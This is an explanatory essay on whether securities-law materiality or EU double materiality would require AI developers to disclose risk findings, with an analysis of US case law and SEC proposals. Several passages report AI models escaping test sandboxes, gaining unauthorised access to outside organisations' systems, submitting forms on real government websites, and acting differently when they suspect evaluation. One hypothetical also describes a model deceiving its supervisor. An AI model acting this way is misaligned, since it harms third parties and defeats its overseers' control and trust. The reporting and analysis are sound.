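# Financial Materiality and Double Materiality as Tests for Disclosing AI Risk Findings

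## What a materiality test decides, and the AI findings at issue

Disclosure rules usually use a materiality test to decide which information is important enough for a company to publish. Legal systems differ on whose interests count. US securities law bases the test on investors' interests. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules also consider the company's effects on people and the environment, an approach known as double materiality. The difference matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of what they learn from testing a model concerns people who are not their investors.

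In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also raised from "very low" to "low" its rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour by the model would lead to catastrophic harm. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after that summer's disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

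Suppose the company's finance staff rerun their forecasts and almost nothing changes. No customer leaves, no regulator has grounds for a large fine, and the safeguards cost the same as before. (This scenario is invented; the system card has no profit forecast.) Most of the people who would suffer from an attack carried out with the model's help are not shareholders, so the added danger is an externality, a cost that a company's activity imposes on others and that the company does not pay. Anthropic did disclose its finding, in a document of its own design. Whether the law would have required it to do so depends on more than how important the finding is.

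### A filter, and four questions about it

A materiality test picks out, from everything a company knows about itself, the information that matters enough to someone to be worth disclosing. A test that is too strict leaves readers uninformed, while one that is too loose buries serious items among trivial ones. A company is not obliged to publish a fact just because it is material; there must also be a duty to disclose, meaning a legal rule that requires publication. Arguments about AI disclosure often confuse materiality with this duty, so it helps to ask four questions separately: to whom the information is important, what duty requires its disclosure, when it must be disclosed, and to what audience.

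The same result can alarm one group and please another. When Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, praised it for roughly doubling its predecessor's rate of finding vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An investor could reasonably see this as good news because it gives customers a reason to buy the model, but it also gives anyone who runs unpatched software a reason to worry.

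Safety decisions can have a similar effect. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence about what investors think of safety, because unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough at the company had circulated over the weekend and Amodei's post also set out his proposals for regulation. Still, the rise makes it hard to assume that news about danger and news about profit will point in the same direction.

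*Is there a duty?* US federal law creates little duty to disclose the September finding. A Reuters explainer of 16 September 2026, carried by CNA, found no single federal law aimed at developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and no broad requirement that they disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. General laws apply to particular consequences. All 50 states require notice to people whose personal data a breach has exposed. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. Listed companies must report cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear obligation to publish it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or special rule for its industry.

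The September case, as supposed here, would fall into that gap except in California, where a new statute requires large developers to publish their risk assessments. Bills then before Congress would have closed part of the gap by requiring companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Anthropic was still private at the time of the explainer. It has since listed, so the investor trigger can now apply to it too, while the other triggers are unchanged.

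A materiality test can determine when a company must disclose. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, so the deadline depends on the company's own judgement. Without a deadline, disclosure can take months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during a test of its cybersecurity skills. Google, whose parent company was listed throughout, made this public on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Four months may make no difference to a shareholder, but it could matter a good deal to other firms running similar tests, which might have checked their own.

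A company can disclose a fact to a regulator without publishing it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, filed a confidential draft registration for a share offering with the SEC in June 2026, which let it begin preparing for the offering without releasing financial statements or risk disclosures (The Paypers, *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*, 2026). Confidentiality may also protect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, among other things, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but withheld the names from the public, partly at the organisations' request and partly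 to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A finding can therefore be very important to the public and still be a poor candidate for publication in full.

### The two tests

Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important or, in a second formulation, if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information already available to investors. This is a form of financial materiality, which judges importance by the decisions of investors and lenders. The EU words its test slightly differently. Harm to outsiders can count, but usually only if it also affects the company, for example through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a damaged reputation. The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering follows this logic. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that it covers the possibility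 that models will develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and connects this to regulatory intervention, reputational harm and an adverse effect on the business. Some of the effects on a company can be small. California's statute allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). One such fine would be about 0.006% of that revenue.

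Under double materiality, a matter is reportable if it is material financially, by its impact, or both. The test belongs to the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which set out how companies report under the directive. Impact materiality is judged by the company's actual or potential effects on people and the environment. For harms, it depends largely on severity, meaning how grave and widespread the effect is and how hard it is to remedy. The September finding could therefore qualify even if the profit forecast did not change. The test decides only whether a finding is important enough to report. Whether a particular AI developer falls under the directive, and how soon a finding would appear in an annual report, are separate questions.

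### Capabilities, misalignment and incidents

Three kinds of information are at stake, and the news coverage often mixes them.

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result on whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through weapons or cyberattacks. Developers usually measure against a capability threshold, a level of skill set in advance at which the risk becomes severe enough to call for new safeguards. A model reaches CB-1, one of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Other capability results are plain scores. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered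 89.6% of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Results of this kind show what a model can do when someone directs it to, but not what it will do without being directed.

A misalignment finding is evidence that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, for example by deceiving them or exceeding its authority. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment for running a model safely, and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. So between two successive versions, the model became more capable of harm but, on this measure, less inclined to break its limits. A single verdict of "more dangerous"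 or "safer" would have left out one of these changes.

The second half is also less certain. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic conceded that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. This is awkward for a materiality test, because investors and the public would both be judging a number whose meaning the developer itself cannot determine precisely.

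An incident occurs when a model's conduct reaches real systems or real people. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing in three cases and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review covered 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU. Incidents are therefore rare relative to the amount of testing, and a company may not know it has had one until it looks. They are the easiest of the three kinds for existing law to cover, because there is a victim and perhaps a breach. They also change how people interpret the other two, as when the summer's incidents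 led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for a model that had not yet been released.

### Where developers report these findings now

Most of this information reaches the public through kinds of documents that developers created themselves. One is the system card, which developers publish when they release a model and which describes how the model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, alignment and child safety. It includes some unflattering results. For example, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, the model refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

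A risk report covers the whole company, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its analysis with misalignment in high-stakes settings and includes unreleased models, which system cards would not yet cover. The public version is redacted. Anthropic has also begun publishing more frequent standalone reports on its models' behaviour, such as the one about government websites.

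Safety frameworks, which come earlier in the sequence, are policies in which a developer states its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model nears them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. Only three, those of Google DeepMind, the Korean company Naver and xAI, listed misalignment or loss of control by name among the threats they covered. That count is a year old, and Anthropic's risk report shows that practice has changed since. Like a materiality test, a capability threshold marks the point where a result starts to matter. But the developer writes it, can rewrite it, and uses it to decide on safeguards, with publication as a side effect. California now requires large developers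 to do part of this reporting, so not all of it is voluntary.

### Which developers report to the SEC

The securities-law test has most force for companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. These companies file a 10-K each year, an 8-K for a significant event and an S-1 registration statement before a share offering. In December 2026 they include most of the leading US developers. Alphabet (the parent of Google and Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft have been in this group for many years. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 20 May and listed on 12 June. In August, *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered its first results as a public company.

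Anthropic is the newest listed AI developer. The SEC declared its registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) called it the first frontier AI company to list, which is true only if we exclude SpaceX and the older technology groups. An AI safety finding has to be very large to noticeably affect the earnings of Alphabet or Microsoft, which also sell advertising and office software, whereas Claude is Anthropic's main source of income.

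OpenAI remains private. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that when the company announced its confidential filing in June, it warned that a listing might take a while because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By the time of Anthropic's debut, OpenAI did not plan to go public until 2027, according to *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). US law already forbids OpenAI to defraud people who buy its shares, but the company doesn't have to file a 10-K or meet the four-day deadline for 8-Ks. If OpenAI and Anthropic got the same alarming test result this month, only Anthropic would have to consider whether it had to file an 8-K.

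## The securities-law test: what a reasonable investor would consider important

The Supreme Court developed the US test in cases about a takeover vote, a merger that a company denied, and a cold remedy. SEC staff added guidance for accountants. Neither the Court nor the SEC staff was considering AI, so applying their words to a model's test results takes some care.

### "Would", not "might"

In February 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries' voting shares from TSC's founder and his family. The founder and his son resigned from TSC's board, and five of National's nominees joined it. By October the board, with those nominees abstaining, had approved a proposal to liquidate TSC and sell all its assets to National. The two companies then recommended the deal to shareholders in a joint proxy statement, the document that informs a shareholder vote. Northway, a TSC shareholder,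 sued over facts the statement left out. Some concerned how far National already controlled TSC, and others concerned the price, including unfavourable information from an investment bank whose earlier, favourable opinion the statement had reported.

In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's definition of material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important" because it set the bar too low. Under the stricter standard that Justice Thurgood Marshall set out, a missing fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* think it important when casting a vote. The change from "might" to "would" matters a good deal because a shareholder might consider almost any fact important.

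Northway had to show only that a missing fact would have had "actual significance" in the reasonable shareholder's deliberations, not that it would have changed anyone's vote. The Court also described a material fact as one that the reasonable investor would have viewed as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. This wording takes account of what people already know. If newspapers have covered a lawsuit for months, the company's own description of it may change very little, even if the lawsuit is important. Much of what Anthropic finds in testing is already public in its system cards, so repeating one of those findings in a 10-K might not alter the mix much, while disclosing a finding that has never left the company would be more likely to.

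The test is objective, so a shareholder cannot win just by showing that she personally cared about the information. In setting the standard, Marshall wanted courts to resolve doubts in favour of shareholders, because managers control what goes into a proxy statement and nobody can be certain afterwards how a vote would have gone with better information. But he also thought that too low a standard would frighten managers into burying shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

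Northway did not win summary judgment. The Court held that a judge can find an omission material without a trial only when it is so obviously important that reasonable minds could not differ, and none of the omissions in this case met that standard on the record before it. This is a reason for caution about calling any AI finding "obviously material", since materiality usually depends on the particular facts.

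### Weighing an event that may never happen

TSC's proxy statement omitted existing facts. Materiality is harder to judge when an event may or may not happen, as with the possible merger between Combustion Engineering and Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Antitrust worries had deterred Combustion in the 1960s, but representatives of the two companies began meeting in September 1976. By October, Combustion's strategic plan included the line "Acquire Basic Inc. $30 million", according to the text of the opinion on FindLaw. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. When the truth came out, the share price rose, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued to recover the gains they had missed, as *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013) recounts.

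In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the TSC standard from proxy votes to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. Under Justice Harry Blackmun's approach, the materiality of merger talks depends on the probability that the merger will happen and on its significance to the company if it does, rather than on whether the two sides have agreed in principle. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described this as a midpoint between disclosing all talks and letting executives deny everything until the day of the announcement. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the principals bear on the probability. The size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price bear on the significance, according to a summary of the case by Casebriefs, a site for law students.

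Suppose a furniture maker's shares trade at $40 and a rival is thinking of paying $60. The gain for shareholders would be $20 a share, and multiplying it by the probability of a deal gives a rough idea of what the news is worth to them at each stage. (The company and the figures are invented.)

| Stage of the talks | Chance of a deal | Expected gain per share | As a share of the $40 price |
|---|---|---|---|
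| The two chief executives have lunch | 2% | $0.40 | 1% |
| The rival's bankers have studied the accounts | 25% | $5 | 12.5% |
| Both boards vote next week | 80% | $16 | 40% |

Few investors would care about the lunch, and hardly anyone would knowingly sell at $40 in the week of the vote. The talks become material somewhere in between, but the justices did not say where. They asked for the two factors to be weighed and gave no formula or cut-off, so the multiplication is only an aid to judgement. There is also no minimum probability. If the rival were thinking of paying $400 a share, a 2% chance would be worth $7.20, or 18% of the $40 share price, and the lunch would look much more important. No single event short of the deal closing is necessary or sufficient to make the talks material.

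An event's magnitude is measured relative to the company. If the furniture maker has 10 million shares, the deal costs $600 million, which is 0.3% of the value of a buyer worth $200 billion. The deal would be small for that buyer even if it were certain to happen. The same event can therefore be material for one party and not for the other.

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, which makes this test awkward for catastrophic risks. On the arithmetic above, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that destroys the company has an expected cost of a thousandth of the company's value, whether the accident kills ten people or ten million. An investor could still reasonably think the risk important, and nothing in *Basic* rules that out. But the extra deaths do not increase the magnitude of the loss once the company is worth nothing.

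Blackmun's opinion also held that a fact does not become material merely because a company has publicly denied it, according to the summary of the ruling in the Taiwanese Judicial Yuan's *美國聯邦最高法院憲法判決選譯 (III)*, a volume of translated US decisions. A developer that falsely denied a trivial glitch would not make the glitch material by doing so.

### Why 5% is only a starting point

By the 1990s, many accountants tended to treat an error as immaterial if it changed an item in the accounts by less than 5%. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, was concerned that some companies were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings. His staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99, which sets out the staff's interpretation and does not have the force of a rule.

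The staff began with an example in which a company discovers errors that together overstate its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Management and the auditor conclude that they can leave the accounts alone because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff said they cannot assume the errors are unimportant on that basis. A percentage can support a preliminary assumption that an error is probably unimportant, but the company then has to consider everything else it knows.

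If two cents is 4% of earnings, the company earned about 50 cents a share but reported 52. If analysts had forecast 51 cents (a figure not in the staff's example), the error would have made a missed forecast look like a beaten one.

The staff said that qualitative factors could make a small error material, such as whether it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, conceals a change in the trend of earnings or turns a loss into a profit. Other factors are whether the error keeps the company in apparent compliance with a regulation or a loan agreement, increases the managers' pay or helps to conceal an unlawful transaction. An error in something that the company could have measured exactly is also harder to excuse than one in an estimate. An error in a division that brings in little money is more likely to be material if management has told investors that the company's future depends on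 that division. Several large technology companies have told investors something similar about AI.

The SEC staff called the potential market reaction "too blunt an instrument" to settle by itself whether an error is material. But they said managers who expect, from past experience, that disclosing an error will move the share price significantly should take that into account.

A company must also consider errors both individually and together, so three errors that each inflate profit by 2% count as a combined 6%. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are misleading even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit correct. Small errors that recur over several years can become material through their cumulative effect. A company that makes small errors on purpose may break the law on keeping accurate books even if none of them is material.

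All of this concerns errors in financial statements, and in the Federal Register (1999) version the staff disclaimed any intention of giving definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. Many AI findings have no line in the accounts to which a 5% threshold could apply. Still, the staff were drawing on the Supreme Court's total-mix test, and Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, said in a press release that the bulletin did "not break any new ground". So the reasoning, if not the checklist, ought to carry over to AI findings. A test result that costs almost nothing to deal with could matter because it reveals a breach of the law or undercuts what management has been telling investors. Several minor results that can each be explained individually could matter because together they form a pattern.

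### Evidence that falls short of proof

A further difficulty is that a few bad results may be due to chance. The Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, and Zicam products brought in about 70% of its revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action*. The company had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell (anosmia). Matrixx called any suggestion of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". It also issued a press release implying that studies had cleared Zicam, although it had conducted no studies of anosmia and the scientific evidence at the time could not establish whether there was a link.

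Matrixx's share price fell about 24%, from $13.05 on 5 February 2004 to $9.94 the next day, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5. Matrixx replied that the reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning too many for chance to be a plausible explanation. Echoing Marshall's concern about an avalanche of trivial information, it argued that without such a rule companies would feel pressure to publish every complaint, and investors would be unable to pick out the ones that mattered.

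The justices rejected the argument unanimously. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that it rested on the premise that statistical significance is "the only reliable indication of causation" (quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet). Doctors, regulators and courts often act on other kinds of evidence, and she wrote that "it stands to reason that in certain cases reasonable investors would as well" (quoted in Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*).

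Justice Sotomayor did not treat every complaint as material. Among the many people who take a cold remedy, some will lose their sense of smell for unrelated reasons, so a report alone does not show that the remedy is to blame. "Something more is needed", she wrote, and it can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports". Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright-Line Test for Materiality* adds that statistical significance remains a relevant consideration.

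The justices decided only that the investors had alleged enough for their case to go ahead, not that Zicam causes anosmia. The press release also mattered, because a company need not disclose even material reports unless something it has said about the product would be misleading without them, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*.

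### A handful of transcripts

Suppose a developer has many thousands of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its model wrote and did during tests, and in five of them the model deceives the person supervising it. After *Matrixx*, the developer would have to look at the source, content and context of those five, and could not dismiss them just because five cases in thousands are statistically meaningless.

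Transcripts from a team whose job is to provoke bad behaviour would probably worry an investor less than transcripts from ordinary work for a customer. Copying a password and then hiding the fact is more serious than telling a white lie in a role-playing exercise. An investor would also consider whether the model had reason to think the situation was real, how much of the company's revenue depends on the model, and what the company has told the public. A developer that had advertised its model as never exceeding its instructions would be in a position much like that of Matrixx after its press release.

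The comparison with Zicam is imperfect, though. The doubt in that case was whether the product had made people lose their sense of smell. A transcript leaves little doubt about what the model did, but it is unclear what the five cases predict, because the model might never behave that way outside the test. On the other hand, a low rate is less reassuring for a product that performs the same sort of task a vast number of times. One deception in every 10,000 tasks would mean about 100 in a million.

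Developers themselves act on evidence this thin. The breaches Anthropic found in its own records came to about one in every 47,000 test runs, yet they were among the disclosures that led it to raise its risk rating. Sotomayor argued that if experts take such evidence seriously, a reasonable investor may too, and that reasoning seems to fit here. In the terms of *Basic*, though, the transcripts only raise the probability that something is wrong with the model, and someone still has to assess how much it would matter to the company.

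### Investors who care about more than money

The reasonable investor is a hypothetical person, so somebody has to decide what she cares about. If an AI developer learned that its model gives real help to people planning chemical attacks, a shareholder might want to know, even on the rather artificial assumption that the finding had no bearing on the company's future profits. She might not wish to own part of such a business, or she might want to vote against the directors who kept quiet about it. Would the law consider her a reasonable investor?

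Marshall's wording leaves room for a shareholder with ethical concerns. He referred to what a shareholder would consider important in deciding how to vote, without mentioning profit, and said the proxy rules were meant to let shareholders make "an informed choice". But the disputed facts in *TSC* and *Basic* bore on the price shareholders would get for their shares, and those in *Matrixx* concerned a product that supplied most of the company's revenue. None of the three cases required the justices to decide whether information that matters to shareholders ethically but not financially is material.

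SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called it "indisputable" in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026) that the common interest of reasonable investors is the financial return on their investment. In his view, information must therefore, "at a minimum", help someone evaluate that return to be material. He cited two other officials in support. Commissioner Hester Peirce accepted in March 2026 that it is "not unreasonable" to consider non-economic factors when investing, but argued that a person is an investor because she considers economic returns. Elad Roisman took a similar position as a commissioner in 2021.

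All investors care about returns, but it does not follow that a reasonable investor could consider nothing else important, and Peirce nearly concedes this. The better argument for Atkins's reading is practical. Investors disagree about ethics far more than about wanting to make money, so a test that admitted everyone's values would have no obvious stopping point. One investor would want to know about animal testing, another about political donations, and the avalanche of information that Marshall warned about would follow. A defender of the broader reading could reply that "substantial likelihood" already screens out minority concerns, and that a danger to thousands of lives is hardly a minority concern. The opinions do not settle this disagreement. Atkins gave his own view in a speech, which does not bind a court but does indicate how the agency is likely to write its rules while he runs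 it.

The difference between the two readings may matter less than the rhetoric suggests. Atkins's condition excludes a reason for caring about a fact, but it doesn't exclude any subject. Evidence that a model helps attackers can still be material under his reading if it bears on the company's prospects. Ethical objections can also become financial. If enough investors would refuse to hold the shares, the price will fall, and even a shareholder with no interest in ethics would like to know beforehand. The two readings do differ on findings that many people would find disturbing but few would trade on.

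Atkins has also complained that people have "hijacked" the word *material* or replaced it with phrases such as "double materiality" and "decision useful", which in his view have no standing in the case law. This is a fair reading of the Supreme Court's opinions on double materiality, since none of the three counts an effect on outsiders for its own sake. His objection to "decision useful" is harder to understand, because the Court's test is about what investors would consider important to a decision. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) even describes Atkins's own standard as "financial and decision-useful materiality".

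### What the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC cannot rewrite the Supreme Court's definition, but it can change what companies must report. Regulation S-K sets those requirements for everything outside the financial statements. In January 2026, SEC Chair Atkins opened a review of the whole regulation in a statement republished as *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, complaining that it elicits a lot of immaterial information along with the material. The SEC had received more than 100 comment letters by July. Several large law firms recommended a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit information that Regulation S-K specifically calls for if the company judged it immaterial. Atkins said that this "may be helpful" and expected market pressure to lead companies to disclose whatever else investors wanted.

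A rule along these lines has not appeared yet. The SEC's regulatory agenda listed a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" for October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026), but on 23 November A&O Shearman was still describing a line-by-line review in progress. Other proposals have come out:

- In May the SEC proposed to let companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. It also proposed to raise the threshold for full disclosure requirements from $700 million to $2 billion, which by its own estimate would leave about 81% of reporting companies below the line, and to give all newly public companies at least five years before the full requirements apply.
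- In September it proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which gives shareholders a federal right to put their own proposals to a vote in a company's proxy statement.
- On 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed to make its rules on executive pay "more principles-based and materiality-driven". Companies would usually report on two executives instead of five or more, and the reporting threshold for perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026).

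None of these is about AI, but some would affect what investors learn about it. A company could wait longer to disclose a worrying finding that does not require an 8-K, because its next periodic report could come later. Shareholders who want a developer to report on the dangers of its models would lose the federal route for requesting this and would have to rely on state law and the company's governing documents. That loss would most affect investors who care about public safety for its own sake, whose interests Atkins already regards as outside the test. In his statement on the pay proposal, quoted in Goodwin's *SEC Releases Highly Anticipated Proposal To Reform Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), he contrasted the needs of the reasonable investor with "the specialized tastes of a specific investor".

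The overlay would probably be the most important change if the SEC adopted it. A fixed requirement applies whether or not the company thinks the answer matters. Under an overlay, disclosure would depend almost entirely on the company's own judgement of materiality, so a developer inclined to see a test result as a curiosity would have more room to leave it out. Atkins accepts that his approach relies on companies to judge well, and in July he told the corporate officers in his audience that "the buck stops with you". A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the rules in early 2027 and doubts that they will all survive a change of administration.

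## Why material findings can still go undisclosed under securities law

A listed company can judge a finding material and still lawfully withhold it. It must disclose the finding only if a rule requires it or if withholding it would make the company's existing statements misleading. The Supreme Court stated the principle in a footnote to *Basic*: "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." Whether an AI developer must publish a test result therefore depends on the specific disclosure rules, which mostly concern the company's revenue, its own computer systems and what it has already told investors.

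### Pure omissions and half-truths

In the leading case, Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 was declining, and its share price fell 41%.

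Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5. Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Moab argued that Macquarie had a duty under Item 303 to report the sulphur cap, and that breaching this duty was enough for a fraud claim. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

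Justice Sotomayor, who had also written *Matrixx*, distinguished pure omissions from half-truths. A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. A half-truth is accurate "only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 forbids companies to omit material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from misleading people. Investors therefore cannot sue under part (b) over a pure omission, because they must point to a statement that the omission made misleading.

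Suppose a listed developer learns in testing that its newest model can break into the control systems of water plants. If its filings don't address the subject, its shareholders have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if they would have considered the finding important. But if the developer states in its 10-K that its safeguards stop customers from using the model for attacks, while staff know that the safeguards often fail, the statement is a half-truth and shareholders may have a claim.

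Moab objected that this reading would give companies "broad immunity" when they fraudulently omit information that the law requires. Sotomayor replied that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still prosecute breaches of its own rules, including Item 303. This is true, but the SEC first has to find out that a company has left something out. The ruling also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to say less, because nobody can accuse a company of a half-truth on a subject it has never raised.

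### Stricter liability in a share offering

Companies face broader liability for the registration statement, such as an S-1, that they file when offering shares to the public. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability if that statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". Sotomayor relied on the contrast between this penalty for silence and the provision behind Rule 10b-5, where Congress used no similar language. A company can also be liable under Section 11 for an honest mistake, whereas investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must show that it intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless.

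| What the company did | Can investors sue? | Can the SEC act? |
|---|---|---|
| Left a required trend out of its 10-K, with no statement made misleading | Not under Rule 10b-5(b) | Yes |
| Left the trend out of its 10-K and so made another statement misleading | Yes, if they can show intent or extreme recklessness | Yes |
| Left the trend out of a registration statement | Yes, under Section 11, without showing intent | Yes |

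Section 11 doesn't require a company to include everything material. Jia's *The LLM Public Offering* explains that an S-1 must contain whatever the form specifically requires, plus any material information needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Investors also judge the S-1 as of the day it took effect. For Anthropic that was 18 November 2026, so a finding its staff first made in December could not make the S-1 incomplete.

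### Risk factors and known trends

Item 105 of Regulation S-K is the most obvious place to disclose bad news about a model. As Jia notes, it requires a "Risk Factors" section, where the company must set out any material reasons why its shares are a risky or speculative purchase and briefly explain what each one means for the business. But it requires companies to disclose the risks, not the evidence for them. A developer could write that criminals may misuse its models, and that lawsuits and regulation might follow, without mentioning that last month's tests showed misuse to be much more likely than previously thought.

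Item 303 demands more disclosure of what management knows, but only about trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales, revenue or income. Suppose the developer's managers decide that they cannot release a model they had expected to provide a third of next year's revenue. They would probably have to discuss the uncertainty about that revenue, but they might be able to do so without describing what the model did in testing.

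Item 303 is also poorly suited to unlikely catastrophes. Under the *Basic* balancing test, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin may be material because the loss would be so large. But the same event is hard to call "reasonably likely", so a company that reported it at all would probably do so as a risk factor.

### Warning that something "could" happen when it already has

General warnings protect a company best while the danger is still hypothetical. In March 2018 Google discovered that since 2015 a flaw in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked as private. Google kept just two weeks of the relevant activity logs, so it could only estimate that the flaw had exposed hundreds of thousands of users, and it could not tell how many developers had misused the data.

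According to the shareholders' complaint, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and that it "almost guarantees" Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. Facebook was then in trouble because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained its users' data. The complaint alleges that Pichai and Larry Page, who ran the parent company, Alphabet, decided to say nothing. Alphabet stated in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in October, and Alphabet's share price fell by about $76 over three days.

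In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Rhode Island sued Alphabet on behalf of its state employees' pension fund. A district court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived part of it. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2021) held that a warning about risks that "could" or "may" occur can mislead a reasonable investor when the company knows they have already occurred.

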